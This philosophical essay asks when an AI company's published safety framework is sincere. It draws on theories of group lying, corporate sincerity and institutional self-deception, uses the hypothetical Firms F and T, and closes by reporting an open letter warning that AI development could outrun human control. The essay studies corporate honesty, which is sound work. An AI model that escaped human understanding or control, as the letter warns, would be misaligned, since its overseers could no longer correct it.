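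The condition about belief is also too narrow, because groups are often unsure. In another of Marsili's cases, loosely based on the run-up to the Iraq war, the members of a security council agree that Iraq probably has no weapons of mass destruction, though they cannot rule out that it does. They hide the contrary evidence and write that Iraq "possesses weapons of mass destruction". The council does not outright believe that this is false, but it is surely lying. Marsili therefore counts a group's assertion as insincere if the group is more confident that the claim is false than that it is true.

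This test helps with safety claims, which are nearly always uncertain. If Firm F thinks its safeguards will probably fail, it cannot excuse saying "our safeguards work" by pointing out that they might. But a threshold of even odds is lenient. A firm only 55 per cent confident in its safeguards could say the same without counting as insincere, and anyone who relied on the statement would feel badly misled. For claims about severe dangers, it seems fairer to ask whether the company is as confident as its wording suggests.

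### Contradicting the organisation's own experts

Neither Lackey nor Marsili settles how to judge an organisation's statement when its leaders sincerely disagree with its experts. Hormio's main example is the United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). On taking the job in 2019, its new administrator announced that climate change was not one of the top environmental crises, though the agency's scientists had been reporting otherwise for years. He had full authority to speak for the EPA and may well have believed what he said. Hormio argues that the EPA lied, whatever he personally believed.

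She proposes two conditions for an honest statement by an organisation that claims expertise. *Narrative coherence* requires that the statement not conflict with the organisation's earlier statements, its knowledge, or the beliefs of the relevant groups within it, unless the organisation gives a coherent reason for the change, such as new evidence or the admission of a past mistake. The EPA had no new evidence that climate change was less of a threat, so its statement failed this condition. *Narrative intention* requires the organisation to form its position in good faith on the best evidence available to it. Hiring a consultant to give the answer it wants would violate this condition.

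In a second example, scientists at a fictional fossil fuel company tell the board that climate science is sound. The directors think the science is a socialist ploy and pay for an advertisement that calls it poorly understood. Hormio argues that the directors are the operative members on what the company should do about climate change, but the scientists are the operative members on whether the science is reliable. The company therefore believes the science is sound, and its advertisement is a lie. It could honestly have accepted the science and argued that acting immediately would cost too much.

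Hormio also answers Brown's puzzle about what an institution's evidence is. An organisation knows something if the knowledge belongs to the relevant roles and the proper lines of communication, even if it exists only in files that none of its present staff wrote. Firm F therefore knows about the two untested models if the testers' record is part of its normal reporting, but not if the testers kept it in a private notebook. Even if the firm knows, a single false sentence might be an honest mistake. Hormio thinks repetition, or a very wide gap between what an organisation knows and what it claims, points to a lie.

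The EPA is the weaker of her two examples, because calling something a "top" crisis is partly a ranking of priorities, which scientific reports alone cannot settle. She also moves quickly from "not honest" to "lie". If the administrator believed what he said and nobody else meant to mislead anyone, it is hard to find the intention to deceive that her own definition of lying requires. She locates that intention in the incoherence between what the EPA announced and what it knew, but incoherence can also come from carelessness or a change of management.

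An organisation's history bears on its sincerity. If Firm F called an ability dangerous last year and calls it harmless today, the new claim is not sincere just because the directors now believe it. The firm also needs a reason for the change that takes account of what its own testers found.

### Promises

A framework contains promises as well as assertions. "We test every model" describes what Firm F does, while "we will not release a model above the threshold" is a promise. On Searle's account, the promise is sincere if the firm intends to keep it.

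Marsili (2016), in *Lying by Promising*, argues that belief matters here too. A person who promises to do something also asserts that he will do it, so the promise is insincere if he intends not to do it or believes that he won't. Promising a friend a lift and adding that you don't believe you'll turn up sounds as absurd as adding that you don't intend to. Marsili also describes a mechanic who promises to repair a car within a week. He intends to do his best but thinks the damage is so bad that he will almost certainly fail. Marsili calls this insincere as an assertion though not as a promise.

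To find out whether ordinary speakers agree, Marsili ran online surveys about a character called Coco. In the first, 166 people in the United States each read one of four short stories. In one, Coco promised not to drink. He thought he probably wouldn't, but he didn't intend to refrain, and 40 of 44 people said he had lied. In another, he promised to repair a car, intending to do it but expecting to fail, and 30 of 41 said he had lied. In the stories where he had neither the intention nor the belief, about 95 per cent said he had lied. Marsili wondered whether people had chosen "lie" only because they had no milder option, so he let a new group also call the promise deceptive. Even then, 24 of 26 called it a lie when the intention was missing, and 26 of 29 when the belief was missing. The samples were small and the promiser was a single person, so the surveys don't show how people judge companies.

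Groups can lack one of the two attitudes, just as Coco did. In *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, a university faculty faces a petition against taking more money from a disgraced donor, E-Corp. Its members are sure that E-Corp can no longer afford to give any, but they decide to accept the money if it is offered. They then pledge to the students that they never will. The pledge is insincere even though they believe it will come true. To cover such cases, Marsili says that a group lies if it is closer to the opposite of the state of mind its assertion expresses than to that state itself. The faculty meets this condition because it expresses an intention to refuse the money while intending to accept it if offered.

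Firm F could have the mechanic's problem. Suppose it promises an outside audit of every model. Its directors fully intend to arrange the audits, but the staff in charge know that there are too few qualified auditors. The firm then means the promise but has good reason to think it will break it. It ought to promise less, or publish the difficulty along with the promise.

This suggests that judging a whole framework requires looking at more than one group of people. For a statement about what the firm already does, the people whose job is to know whether it is true matter most. A promise depends mainly on the people who can carry it out or cancel it, though the experts' forecasts still count. Someone who interviewed only the directors could find every promise sincere and miss a false statement about testing.

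### Indifference and self-deception

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying from bullshit, in which the speaker doesn't care whether what they say is true. In an example that Marsili adapts from Lackey, environmental groups complain that the chemicals an oil company is using to clean up a spill are toxic. The company's managers agree to announce that the chemicals are safe, without knowing whether this is true or trying to find out. Their statement is insincere on Searle's account because they don't believe it, but it isn't a lie on Marsili's definition because they are no more confident that it is false than that it is true. An AI company that called its safeguards "robust" without having tested them would be in the same position.

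A company can produce the same result without any one person being indifferent. Firm F's policy officer may write that the safeguards work, assuming the engineers have checked. The engineers may assume she is describing a plan. They all care about the truth, but the firm has published a claim that nobody has verified. Whether to call this bullshit or mere negligence probably depends on whether the firm normally checks what it publishes.

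*Institutional self-deception*, a Rhodes University thesis, argues that existing explanations of self-deception in groups describe self-deceived individuals, whether a few leaders or most of the members. It holds that an institution can deceive itself without any individual in it being self-deceived. It treats lying to oneself as a separate phenomenon, and holds that an institution can do this too without any individual in it lying to themselves.

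Suppose Firm F's testers send their manager a long report with several doubtful results. The manager cuts it to two pages because the directors have asked for short papers. An assistant cuts it to one line, "all tests passed", because the board's form has only a box for pass or fail. The directors then sincerely announce that the model is safe. Each person had an ordinary reason, but the form and the rule about short papers reliably remove bad news. If the firm keeps them because they make releases easier, the result can reasonably be called self-deception. Replacing the directors would not help much, and the firm would have to change the form. This fits the thesis's conclusion that prevention should focus on structure and procedures.

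It is less clear whether the announcement is insincere. It is sincere if only the directors' beliefs count. On Hormio's account it is not honest, because it conflicts with what the testers know and have reported. It also fails Eriksson's requirement of good grounds if the directors should have known how little they could learn from their form.

### A text that nobody believes as a whole

A framework may have dozens of authors. Researchers choose the thresholds, engineers describe the safeguards, lawyers soften the wording, and few of them have a view about the whole document. Garibay Garcia (2025), in *Authority and group assertion*, argues that the usual division between speaking together and speaking through a spokesperson leaves out some "radically collaborative assertions" by research groups. He proposes that every group assertion depends on authority to assert on the group's behalf,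 which people can exercise alone or together. That would explain why the framework is Firm F's statement, however many people wrote it, but not how to tell whether the firm believes it.

Marsili leaves that question open even for a single claim. In one example, 10 per cent of a group are certain the claim is true and 20 per cent think it likely, while 15 per cent are certain it is false and 25 per cent think that likely. The remaining 30 per cent are uncertain. More of the group lean towards "false" than "true", but neither side has a majority, and it isn't obvious that everyone's opinion should count equally.

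A whole framework is harder still to assess, because the people who write it can agree on the conclusion for conflicting reasons. Suppose a researcher at Firm F sets a high danger threshold. She knows that some dangerous models will score below it, but assumes that the engineers will build safeguards for those too. The engineer in charge builds safeguards only for models above the threshold, because he assumes it is low enough to catch every dangerous model. Both sincerely believe that the framework will prevent mass harm. On Lackey's theory, the firm itself does not believe this, because their grounds contradict each other. It does not believe the opposite either, so it has not lied. Interviewing them would reveal the contradiction, but not what Firm F would do with a dangerous model that scored just below the threshold.

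## Can sincerity consist in how an organisation is disposed to act?

Firm F's procedures, unlike interviews, might show what it would do with a dangerous model that scored just below its threshold. They determine what its testers look for, who hears about the results and what the release committee has to consider. On a dispositional account of sincerity, Firm F is sincere about its safety commitment if its procedures give it a standing tendency to pursue the commitment's purpose.

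Rozeboom (2025) proposes such an account in *Corporate Sincerity*. He starts from public arguments about whether a company "really means it". Starbucks, for example, declares its support for LGBTQ people every June. It has lobbied the US Senate to pass the Respect for Marriage Act, and it sells expensive coloured drinks for the occasion. Critics say it neglects its part-time LGBTQ staff, and some accuse it of "rainbow washing", or using the cause to improve its reputation. The same question comes up when an organisation asks to be exempt from a general duty because of its convictions, as the retailer Hobby Lobby did.

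Rozeboom gives one definition for both kinds of case. A corporate agent is sincere when it meets two conditions:

- *Expression.* It says or does something that it means others to understand as expressing certain valuing attitudes.
- *Guidance.* The practical functioning of those attitudes guides the statement or action.

Respect and care for people are examples of valuing attitudes. An attitude's practical functioning is its effect on which facts the agent notices when deciding, which reasons count, and how much they count.

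The guidance condition requires more than Searle's account does. On Searle's account, Sara was sincere because she did like vanilla ice-cream, though she didn't know it. But her liking for it played no part in what she told the guards, so if we apply Rozeboom's definition, she was insincere, which seems the better verdict.

### Charity and Carey

Rozeboom had worked out the idea of practical functioning in *Corporate Moral Credit*, which asks when a company deserves credit for doing the right thing. One example is Salesforce, whose promises in response to the Black Lives Matter movement included spending $100 million on Black-owned businesses and suppliers. A cynic can agree that Salesforce ought to do this and still suspect that it only wants to avoid public criticism. We would likewise suspect the motives of a withdrawn neighbour who drops by for a chat and then mentions heavy cabinets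 that need moving next week.

Rozeboom thinks that responding to the reasons that make an action right is not enough to deserve credit for it, though many philosophers think it is. Rozeboom compares two characters. Charity enjoys helping people the way someone else might enjoy baking bread or gardening, but she doesn't particularly care about the people she helps. Carey doesn't enjoy helping for its own sake, but she wants to help the people she meets because she cares about them. If each helps a stranger because the stranger is in need, they respond to the same reason, yet Carey seems to deserve much more credit.

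Rozeboom's explanation is that Carey has *direct concern* for the stranger. She helps for his sake, whereas Charity helps because she likes helping. This difference affects what they do when helping would be wrong. If the stranger would rather manage on his own, Charity's enthusiasm will lead her to interfere, while Carey will notice that he wants to be left alone. So when Charity does the right thing, she does it partly by luck. Rozeboom had already argued in *The Motives for Moral Credit* (2017) that credit depends on such attitudes of goodwill.

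Rozeboom argues that this standard is not too personal for a company whose decisions affect millions of strangers, and he gives the example of paying taxes. One person may pay only from an impulse to do what is right, while another pays out of respect for fellow citizens who are also doing their share. In his view the second person deserves more credit, although neither knows those citizens. He sees a similar difference between a company that only wants to avoid doing wrong, as in Google's old slogan "don't be evil", and one that wants to avoid it because of a wider concern for the people it affects.

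An AI company could easily resemble Charity. It might run excellent danger tests because they lead to good research papers and attract clever staff. As long as the most interesting tests are also the most useful, the public is well protected. But when the most useful test is a dull one that nobody would publish, the company has no reason to run it.

### What respect and care do in a decision

Direct concern is easier to recognise in a company's conduct if we know what role it plays in a person's conduct. Rozeboom analyses respect and care by the roles they play in practical reasoning.

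Suppose that somebody has made a decision about her own affairs. An agent that respects her will tend to:

1. treat her decision as a reason not to interfere with it, and perhaps to support it;
2. set aside other reasons in favour of interfering;
3. keep track of how her further decisions bear on what the agent is thinking of doing;
4. where feasible, give her a chance to weigh in before making a decision that impinges on matters that are hers to settle.

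The reason in the first clause is "preemptive", meaning that it replaces certain other reasons rather than competing with them. Suppose Firm F is studying how well a model persuades people, and a volunteer withdraws and asks the firm to delete her recordings. If the firm respects her, it does not weigh her request against the value of the data.

Care has three parts. An agent that cares for someone:

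1. understands what it is like for her to be in the conditions that result from its actions;
2. keeps track of anything in those conditions that gets in the way of her well-being;
3. wants, as a result, to remove those obstacles, for her sake and not for some further purpose.

An agent with either attitude will consider the person whenever its decisions affect her, not only when she matters to one of its other goals. Rozeboom thinks this is enough for direct concern, but adds that the attitude has to be appropriate to its object. The office company WeWork imposed strict vegetarian policies on its employees to improve their health and help them do their part for the climate. This was a kind of direct concern, but it was also paternalistic, and Rozeboom gives it little credit.

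### Two procedures

A company can write these roles into its rules. Rozeboom imagines a firm like Uber coming to care about its drivers' personal autonomy, and gives it a rule called Procedure 1. When a policy might affect contractors' personal lives, such as one about their social media posts, the firm must leave room for their own decisions unless it has no other way to pursue very important aims. It must also ask contractors for their views, and may ignore those views only for very strong and morally comparable reasons. Rozeboom claims that a firm which reliably follows this rule realises the first clause of respect. The firm could satisfy the clause about keeping track through the surveys and meetings that companies already use to learn about their employees.

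Rozeboom's example for care is a dairy company with a new cheese. The law requires checks on safety and quality, but the company also asks whether the cheese fits into a healthy diet, whether its packaging encourages people to eat too much, and whether farm waste pollutes anyone's surroundings. This gives the company the information that a caring person would want. It still needs something that functions as a desire to protect people. Rozeboom says that a desire directs action towards what the agent wants and keeps relevant information in view. Procedure 2 does both. The company must not seriously consider any plan that would significantly harm the well-being of a group it monitors, unless the harm is necessary to avoid comparable harm to another group it cares for. It must also keep looking for better ways to protect the people concerned.

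These rules are the company's own even if employees follow them only because it is their job. Rozeboom calls such employees alienated participants. Employees do not have to follow the rules perfectly, but the company has to enforce them. If managers openly break Procedure 2 and nobody objects, the rule is not really part of how the company decides.

Procedure 1 makes an exception for "very important company aims", and most companies would count a profitable product launch among those. So a company could follow the procedure faithfully and still give its contractors less than the respect Rozeboom describes. Procedure 2 is stricter, because only comparable harm to other people can justify a harmful plan. But it protects only groups that the company monitors, so it does not stop a company from harming a group if it never looks into what happens to them.

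### Firm F and its twin

The following example applies Rozeboom's account to Firm F, which he does not discuss. Suppose Firm F's framework opens by saying that its purpose is to protect the public from mass harm, and then lists tests for helping with biological weapons and for hacking. Another company, Firm T, has published an identical framework. Both companies run every listed test, and neither has ever released a model that scored above the threshold. They differ in how they fill the three roles of care.

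| Part played by care | Firm F | Firm T |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding people's conditions | Finds out how its models affect people, including people who never use them | Records which models have passed the listed tests |
| Keeping track of harms | Pays a team to look for dangers that are not on the list | Runs the listed tests |
| Wanting to remove harms | Changes the model, the release date or the list because of what the team finds | Acts only if a model fails a listed test |

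Now suppose each company gets a complaint from a customer who was using a trial version of its new model to draft advertisements. The model produced a false rumour about a local bank, and it was so convincing that some of the customer's staff moved their savings. The list doesn't cover the ability to start a bank run. Firm F passes the complaint to the team that looks for unlisted dangers, and the team finds that the model can write thousands of such rumours, each tailored to its reader. The release committee delays the model for two months and adds a test to the framework. Firm T passes the complaint to customer support, which apologises and offers a refund. Firm T releases the model on time, having followed every step in its framework.

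Firm F and Firm T both published a sentence expressing concern for the public, but only Firm F's decisions show that it acts on that concern, so on this account only Firm F is sincere.

Firm F's delay is weak evidence of concern for the public if it was also good for business, perhaps because a newspaper had already heard the rumours or a bank was about to sue. To judge whether concern explains the delay, we have to ask what Firm F would have done if the delay had lost it a large contract and no outsider could ever have traced a bank run to its model. Rozeboom's idea of direct concern leads to the same question, because he requires that an agent's attention to people not depend on how they affect its other aims. A company that looks for harms only when somebody is watching does not meet this requirement.

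These are questions about dispositions, so they have answers even if the circumstances never arise. A young company that has never had to choose between a contract and the public may already have procedures that would lead it to choose the public. Firm T's good record is weak evidence of how it is disposed to act, because the list and the public interest had never conflicted until the complaint arrived.

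Even if a company's attitudes consist in its rules, it can be required to look for harms that no rule specifies, because a rule can be open-ended. Companies monitor changes in demand for their products without a list of every change that might occur. Similarly, Firm F can tell a team to look for any serious danger and give the team money, access and the right to be heard by the release committee. Rozeboom also allows a company's culture to fill part of the role of rules, if it leads employees to play their parts. At Firm F, that might mean that an engineer who notices something worrying reports it even though no procedure requires it. Rozeboom is more cautious about relying on culture, because employees find it harder to examine and question than a written procedure.

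Firm T could stop being insincere by deleting the one sentence in its framework that expresses a concern for the public the company lacks. The framework would then only list some tests and commit the company to running them. This follows from the expression condition, and it seems right. The public would be no safer, but readers would have a more accurate idea of what the company was committing to. The condition also means that anyone assessing a company has to begin with what its words lead people to expect.

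### A framework published for publicity

A company can have all of Firm F's dispositions and still publish its framework insincerely. Suppose Firm F has been looking for unlisted dangers for years without telling anyone. A large customer then asks to see a safety framework, and the communications department writes one in an afternoon, using a competitor's as a model and without asking the safety team. By luck, the document describes the firm's practice quite accurately. Firm F cares about the public, but that care had nothing to do with what it published.

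Rozeboom compares such cases with Kant's shopkeeper, who charges everyone a fair price because it is good for business. The shopkeeper might also be fond of his customers, but if he sets that fondness aside when he decides on prices, he gets no credit for it in judging the prices he charges. To find out whether direct concern motivated a company's action, Rozeboom would ask which procedures the action directly came from, and which procedures the company used to see it through and make sure it achieved its aim. If either answer leaves out the procedures that embody the concern, the concern did not motivate the action.

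For Firm F's framework, the answer to both questions is the communications department. The answers would differ if the safety team had proposed publication so that outside researchers could criticise the list of tests, and if criticisms now went to that team and sometimes led to changes. The communications department could still have chosen the typeface and been the project's keenest supporter, because Rozeboom requires only that the right procedures guide an action in part.

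He also rules out cases in which the right procedures have a good effect by accident. Suppose that Firm F's safety reviews are so slow and unpleasant that its engineers give up on ambitious projects. The firm then produces fewer dangerous models because of its safety procedures, but not because anyone following them found a danger.

Calling the framework insincere may seem harsh when everything in it is true and the firm would behave as readers expect. Someone who only wants to know whether Firm F will hold back a dangerous model can reasonably care more about the firm's dispositions than about how it came to publish the framework. But the guidance condition is of some use to that person too. If the safety team has nothing to do with the framework, nothing keeps it accurate when the team's practices change. If the team drops a test next year, the published framework will still list that test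 as a commitment.

### Are the procedures only an imitation?

In a footnote, Rozeboom considers the objection that a company following a rule for treating people's decisions as authoritative may only be mimicking an agent that really regards them that way. He replies that this is a general worry about functionalism, which defines a state of mind by what it does, and that he cannot address it there.

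Mimicry usually breaks down in cases the mimic hasn't prepared for. An actor who plays a doctor can cope until a patient mentions a symptom that is not in the script. Firm T is in much the same position with its list of tests, whereas Firm F's procedures still pick out harms to people in cases that nobody had foreseen. A swindler might do better than the actor and imitate concern in every case for years, while waiting for a big enough opportunity. But the swindler is disposed to take that opportunity and a caring person is not, so their dispositions differ even while they behave alike. Outsiders may not be able to tell which they are dealing with. That makes it hard to find out whether a company is sincere, but it isn't an objection to defining sincerity by dispositions.

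A critic might insist that something, presumably feeling, would be missing even if Firm F's dispositions matched a caring person's in every possible case.

### Organisations feel nothing

This objection draws on the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who argued that holding people responsible means being ready to respond to them with attitudes such as gratitude and resentment. On Rozeboom's reading, these attitudes are responses to whether others show us goodwill. Goodwill normally involves feelings, which companies lack.

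Rozeboom accepts that companies have no feelings but denies that we value goodwill for the feelings themselves. In most people, feelings are a sign of how much they consider our interests. Somebody who is unmoved when we are hurt will probably give our interests little thought when making decisions, so we trust that person less. We can't infer the same about a company from its lack of feeling, because it would feel nothing however well it treated us.

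Understanding what something is like for another person is the part of care that is hardest to fit into this reply. Rozeboom says that in a decision, such understanding supplies information about the person's condition, which a company can gather by other means. But it also seems to affect how much that information counts. A doctor who has been seriously ill may know the same facts about a treatment as her colleagues, but give more weight to the pain it causes. Still, a company can give harm more weight by rule, as Procedure 2 does by excluding harmful plans from serious consideration, however profitable they might be.

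How much a company's lack of feeling matters probably depends on what the company is expressing. People whom Firm F's model might harm need the firm to hold the model back, and they would lose little if it did so without emotion. An apology is a harder case. The philosopher Amy Sepinwall argues that it is inappropriate to blame companies because they cannot feel remorse, and worries that functionalist accounts leave too much room for corporate insincerity. Rozeboom, discussing the parallel case of a company receiving moral credit, answers that the company's response is sincere enough if it has everything the feeling would contribute to the company's decisions. Extended to Samsung's published apology for the Galaxy Note 7, this view implies that the company was sorry in the relevant sense if the recall changed how it designed and tested phones.

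*Stakeholder-Oriented Firms Have Feelings and Moral Standing Too* argues that people attribute more experience, such as feelings, to companies that serve everyone with a stake in them than to companies that serve profit. This finding is about perceptions and is not evidence that the first kind of company feels anything. It suggests that a company could seem warmer, and perhaps more sincere, just by talking about its stakeholders. Looking at a company's procedures is some protection against mistaking such talk for sincerity.

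### Profit is always among the motives

AI companies need money, and a reputation for safety helps them get it, so it is hard to imagine a safety commitment in which profit played no part. Outsiders also have difficulty finding out how large a part it played. MacDonald (2019) observes that people speculate a great deal about corporate motives but seldom know much about them, because companies make major strategic decisions in secret and can disguise their reasons.

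Rozeboom asks only that direct concern partly guide the action; other motives can guide it too. In one of his examples, a paper manufacturer called Papyrus pays to dredge a river that it and other companies polluted, and keeps paying when the work costs more than expected. If the procedures behind this aimed only to improve its local reputation and so attract reliable employees, the residents may feel some gratitude but should be wary of relying on Papyrus in future. If the procedures also took account of the residents' health and safety, the residents have reason to trust Papyrus more, although it may have gained just as many employees.

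A company with acceptable motives can still be insincere in what it says about them. *Moral licensing, instrumental apology and insincerity aversion* defines insincerity as a mismatch between stated and true intentions, and counts people as insincere if they do not state all their true intentions. A donor who gives both to help others and to look good would be insincere if she claimed to give purely out of altruism. By the same standard, Firm F should say that it also hopes to make money from its models. If it announces that safety is its only concern, it is making a false claim about itself, however good its procedures are.

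"In part" must require more than a safety officer attending the meeting, or any company could satisfy it. Suppose the finance department wants to delay a model because the computers to run it will not arrive until spring, and the safety team wants to delay it because it has found a danger. Concern for the public was part of the reason for the delay if the safety team's finding would have been enough by itself, but not if the committee had already agreed on spring and then asked the safety team for a supporting memo. Rozeboom mentions a related suggestion, that an action deserves less credit the more convenient it is, as when a restaurant gives its leftovers to a food bank because throwing them away would cost as much.

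Profit may also explain why a company has safety procedures. Rozeboom considers companies that adopt good procedures because the law threatens to punish them, and points out that many of us learned to respect other people because our parents threatened to punish us. That respect is our own once it no longer depends on the threat. Firm F may have set up its team to satisfy an insurer, but this origin does not matter much if the team would now carry on with the same budget and authority after the insurer lost interest.

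But suppose that Firm F would not carry on. Every January, its board reviews the team and keeps it only if it has helped sales. Rozeboom argues that an agent deserves the same credit however easily its motives could change. He says the company's motives consist in its present procedures, and change when those procedures do. This is reasonable if we are deciding whether to credit Firm F for something it did last year. It is less convincing for a pledge, which tells people what to expect next year. Liberman's point was that a promise expresses a resolution that will last until the time comes to act. The January review is also one of Firm F's procedures. If we count it, the firm is disposed to protect the public only as long as doing so helps sales, which is not what its framework led anyone to believe.

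### Where the line falls

Dispositions come in degrees. Firm F might hold back a dangerous model if the delay cost it $50 million but not if it cost $5 billion. It might look harder for dangers to its users than for dangers to people in countries where it has no customers. Its engineers might report nine worrying results out of ten. If sincerity consists in dispositions, it must also come in degrees, and it is not obvious how sincere a company needs to be.

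Rozeboom accepts that moral credit comes in degrees. Even Charity deserves a little, because her pleasure in helping people overlaps slightly with care for them. A company deserves more if its concern extends to everyone who is importantly involved with its actions. But he doesn't set a minimum, and probably nobody could set one for all companies and all commitments.

The expression condition draws the line better than a fixed quantity of concern would. A company's dispositions have to be strong and broad enough to match what it meant people to understand. If Firm F writes that it will protect "the public" from mass harm, then a search that covers only people in its own markets falls short. If it writes that it will not release a dangerous model and mentions no limit on the cost, readers will expect it to keep its word even if it loses a contract, though perhaps not if it would go bankrupt,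 since ordinary promises have unspoken limits. But the greater the harm a pledge covers, the more cost people will expect a company to bear before giving the pledge up, and a company that knows its limit is low can state it.

This leaves borderline cases. If Firm F would give up a third of its annual revenue to keep its pledge, but not half, sensible people could disagree about whether it meant the pledge. They should still agree about Firm T, and about a company that would give up nothing. A single verdict on a whole framework may also be a mistake. Firm F could be entirely sincere about biological weapons and half-hearted about fraud, if its biological weapons team has money and authority and its fraud team is one part-time analyst.

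### Sincere but mistaken about the race

Suppose Firm F's board believes somebody will soon build extremely powerful AI, that its competitors are careless, and that the world will be safest if Firm F stays ahead of them. The firm releases a model that its own testers think is dangerous, because it fears a worse company would otherwise take the lead. If the board is wrong, it has increased the danger while trying to reduce it.

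On the dispositional account, such a company can be sincere. Rozeboom describes a company with a poor environmental record that clumsily tries to reduce the damage it does and ends up increasing it. He thinks the company has a partial excuse if direct concern for the environment shaped the procedures behind the attempt, much like a misanthrope who tries to compliment someone but only manages to be condescending. But Firm F's board may be deceiving itself rather than making an honest mistake. Carlsmith lists self-deception among the failures that lie close to sincerity, and the board's belief is very convenient, because it allows the firm to do what a company that cared only about profit would do.

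The procedures can help to tell the two apart. Procedure 2 has an exception for harm that is necessary to avoid comparable harm to others, and the argument for leading the race appeals to that exception. Firm F would have to establish that its release is necessary and that the harm it would prevent is at least comparable to the harm it risks. It would also have to keep checking, since caring for people includes keeping track of how one's actions affect them. Suppose that its most careless competitor announces a six-month delay. If Firm F was hurrying only because of that competitor, it now has six months to make its own model safer, and its procedures should lead it at least to reconsider the release date. If nobody at the firm is responsible for checking whether the argument still holds, then the firm's decisions don't depend on the argument, whatever the directors believe.

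Even if Firm F passes this test, its concern may be objectionable. It has decided that everyone else should bear one risk to avoid another, and has given them no say. This shows care but little respect, and resembles WeWork's attitude to its employees' lunches, though far more is at stake. Rozeboom's two papers together suggest that such a company could express its concern sincerely but deserve little moral credit for it.

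An organisation could also be sincere about the goal of its commitment but insincere about the steps. If the board expected, when it published the framework, to release dangerous models whenever a competitor came close, it did not intend to keep its pledge to hold them back, even if it cared about the public. It could have published what it actually intended, which was to hold back a dangerous model unless a less careful company was about to overtake it.

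## How does an organisation's sincerity differ from its staff's beliefs?

On the dispositional account, whether Firm F means its pledge depends on its procedures, and its staff may not share the aim those procedures serve. If the staff want to prevent mass harm and the procedures direct the firm to prevent it, a visitor who asked the staff whether they cared would get the right answer about the firm. She would also get the right answer if the staff treated the pledge as advertising and nothing in the procedures would stop a dangerous release. She would get the wrong answer if the staff cared but the procedures would not stop such a release, or if the procedures would stop it but the staff did not care.

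Suppose that Firm F has pledged to hold back dangerous models, and that nearly everyone there joined because they were afraid of what AI might do. The sales department sets launch dates six months ahead, in contracts that include penalties for delays. The safety team gets each model four days before launch and reports to a release committee, which uses a form that covers only whether the model passed the listed tests and whether the launch is on schedule. An engineer finds that the new model can help a user to sabotage a town's water supply, which no listed test covers. Her manager is worried and forwards her report to the committee. The committee members are worried too, but the form has no place for the finding and none of them has the authority to break a contract, so the firm releases the model on schedule. Nobody has lied or stopped caring, but the firm's pledge is insincere because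 the firm was never disposed to hold back a dangerous model.

Suppose instead that the staff took their jobs for the pay and seldom think about the public. Firm F gives its testers a bonus for every serious danger they find outside the list, once an outside reviewer has confirmed it. The release manager loses a year's bonus if a model is released with a confirmed danger unresolved, and the sales department cannot overrule her. The engineer finds the same danger and is pleased about the money. The release manager protects her income by holding the model back until somebody fixes the problem. The firm has acted as its pledge led people to expect, although none of its staff would have been troubled by the risk to the public.

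### Following a rule for the money

Rozeboom draws on the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro to explain how a company can have a concern that its employees lack. The staff in the second story are what Shapiro calls *alienated participants*, people who carry out an organisation's procedures to do their jobs and get paid, without supporting its wider aims. Bratman had modelled a company's acceptance of a procedure as a web of intentions, in which each person intends to do their part partly by way of what the others do. Bratman claimed only that such a web would be enough, and Rozeboom thinks a company needs less. It needs rules that assign people to roles and authorise some of them to make decisions that the others must follow, and it needs somebody to enforce those rules. Alienated participants will then act in the same way as colleagues who believe in the aim.

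The people who adopt the procedure can be just as indifferent. Rozeboom imagines executives choosing Procedure 1, the rule about leaving room for contractors' own decisions. The chief executive likes it because it may make contractors more innovative, and the finance chief because satisfied contractors leave less often, which saves money. Neither acts out of respect for the contractors. Rozeboom accepts that such policies often start with somebody who cares, and mentions Bob Chapman, whose compassion for his employees seems to have shaped the policies of the company he runs, Barry-Wehmiller. But once employees treat a procedure as part of their jobs, it works the same way whatever the reasons for adopting it.

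Rozeboom adds that a company could replace all these people in the middle of an activity and still function the same way. If Firm F's testers, release manager and directors all left while the model was on hold, and successors took over their posts under the same rules, the model would stay on hold. This is easier to believe if they leave one at a time, because newcomers learn a lot from the people still there.

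### Would anyone object if the rule went?

A company like this looks fragile. If the finance chief decides that the testers' bonuses are a waste of money, nobody at Firm F has a reason to defend the bonuses on the public's behalf. Rozeboom considers the objection that a company's concern for people seems accidental if its staff would hardly resist changing the procedures that embody it.

His reply relies on his view that a company's motives are its present procedures, and that how easily they could change does not affect its moral credit. He gives two reasons. First, if people deserved credit only when their good motives were no accident, no ordinary person would deserve any. Carey helps people because she cares about them, and we give her credit for it even though she might have turned out callous if other parents had raised her. Second, acting well on one occasion is different from having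 a good character, so someone without settled good traits can still do a kind thing out of kindness.

These are good reasons where moral credit is concerned, but the comparison with Carey is less helpful for a pledge. Carey got her motives through the luck of her upbringing, while the worry about Firm F is how easily it could lose its motives. Carey is unlikely to become callous within days because of a memo, as a firm might.

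Rozeboom's definition of a corporate agent in *Corporate Sincerity* gives a reason to judge an organisation's sincerity partly by how easily it can change its arrangements, as with the board's January review of the safety team. The definition requires such an agent to have what Hart called secondary rules, which create procedures and offices for revising and enforcing the group's other rules. If one signature can abolish the testers' bonuses, that fact is already part of how Firm F is disposed to act on the day it publishes its pledge.

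The objection is weaker as a prediction about staff. Indifferent people may well fight to keep a procedure that pays them, and the testers at Firm F would presumably protest if they stood to lose their bonuses. A firm can also employ a lawyer to argue against every proposal to weaken the safety rules. But somebody can abolish the lawyer's post, and any further post set up to protect it. Ultimately, the protection has to come from people who would object without being paid to, or from somebody the firm's managers cannot remove.

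### What convinced staff add

Bonuses reward what a firm can measure. If Firm F pays for each confirmed danger, a tester who only wants the money will report one danger as five small ones. She will also avoid a search that might take a year and turn up nothing, although the worst danger may be the one that takes a year to find. The firm can improve the scheme, but only if somebody notices that it is failing. An employee who wants to prevent mass harm has a reason to notice, and to do the slow work even if it earns no bonus.

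Conviction also helps with enforcement. Rozeboom requires the people in charge of a rule to respond to violations they know about, but in practice, whether they find out depends a good deal on whether anybody wants to know. A release manager who cares only about her bonus would rather not hear of a danger that no reviewer has yet confirmed. The people with the most to contribute may be outside the safety team. A salesman who hears a customer describe a frightening use of the model gets no bonus for reporting it, so he will probably do so only if he is worried himself.

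Most companies have some convinced staff and some who are there for the pay, and Firm F would be wise to have procedures that make use of both. But it should not assume that convinced staff will always defend its safety rules. People who fear a dangerous technology may also be sure that they must build it before someone worse does. They might drop a test to save time, and do so with more determination than an employee who only wanted to avoid trouble.

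### The July letter

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed the open letter Pacing the Frontier (2026). It warned of "a real risk" that AI development would outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

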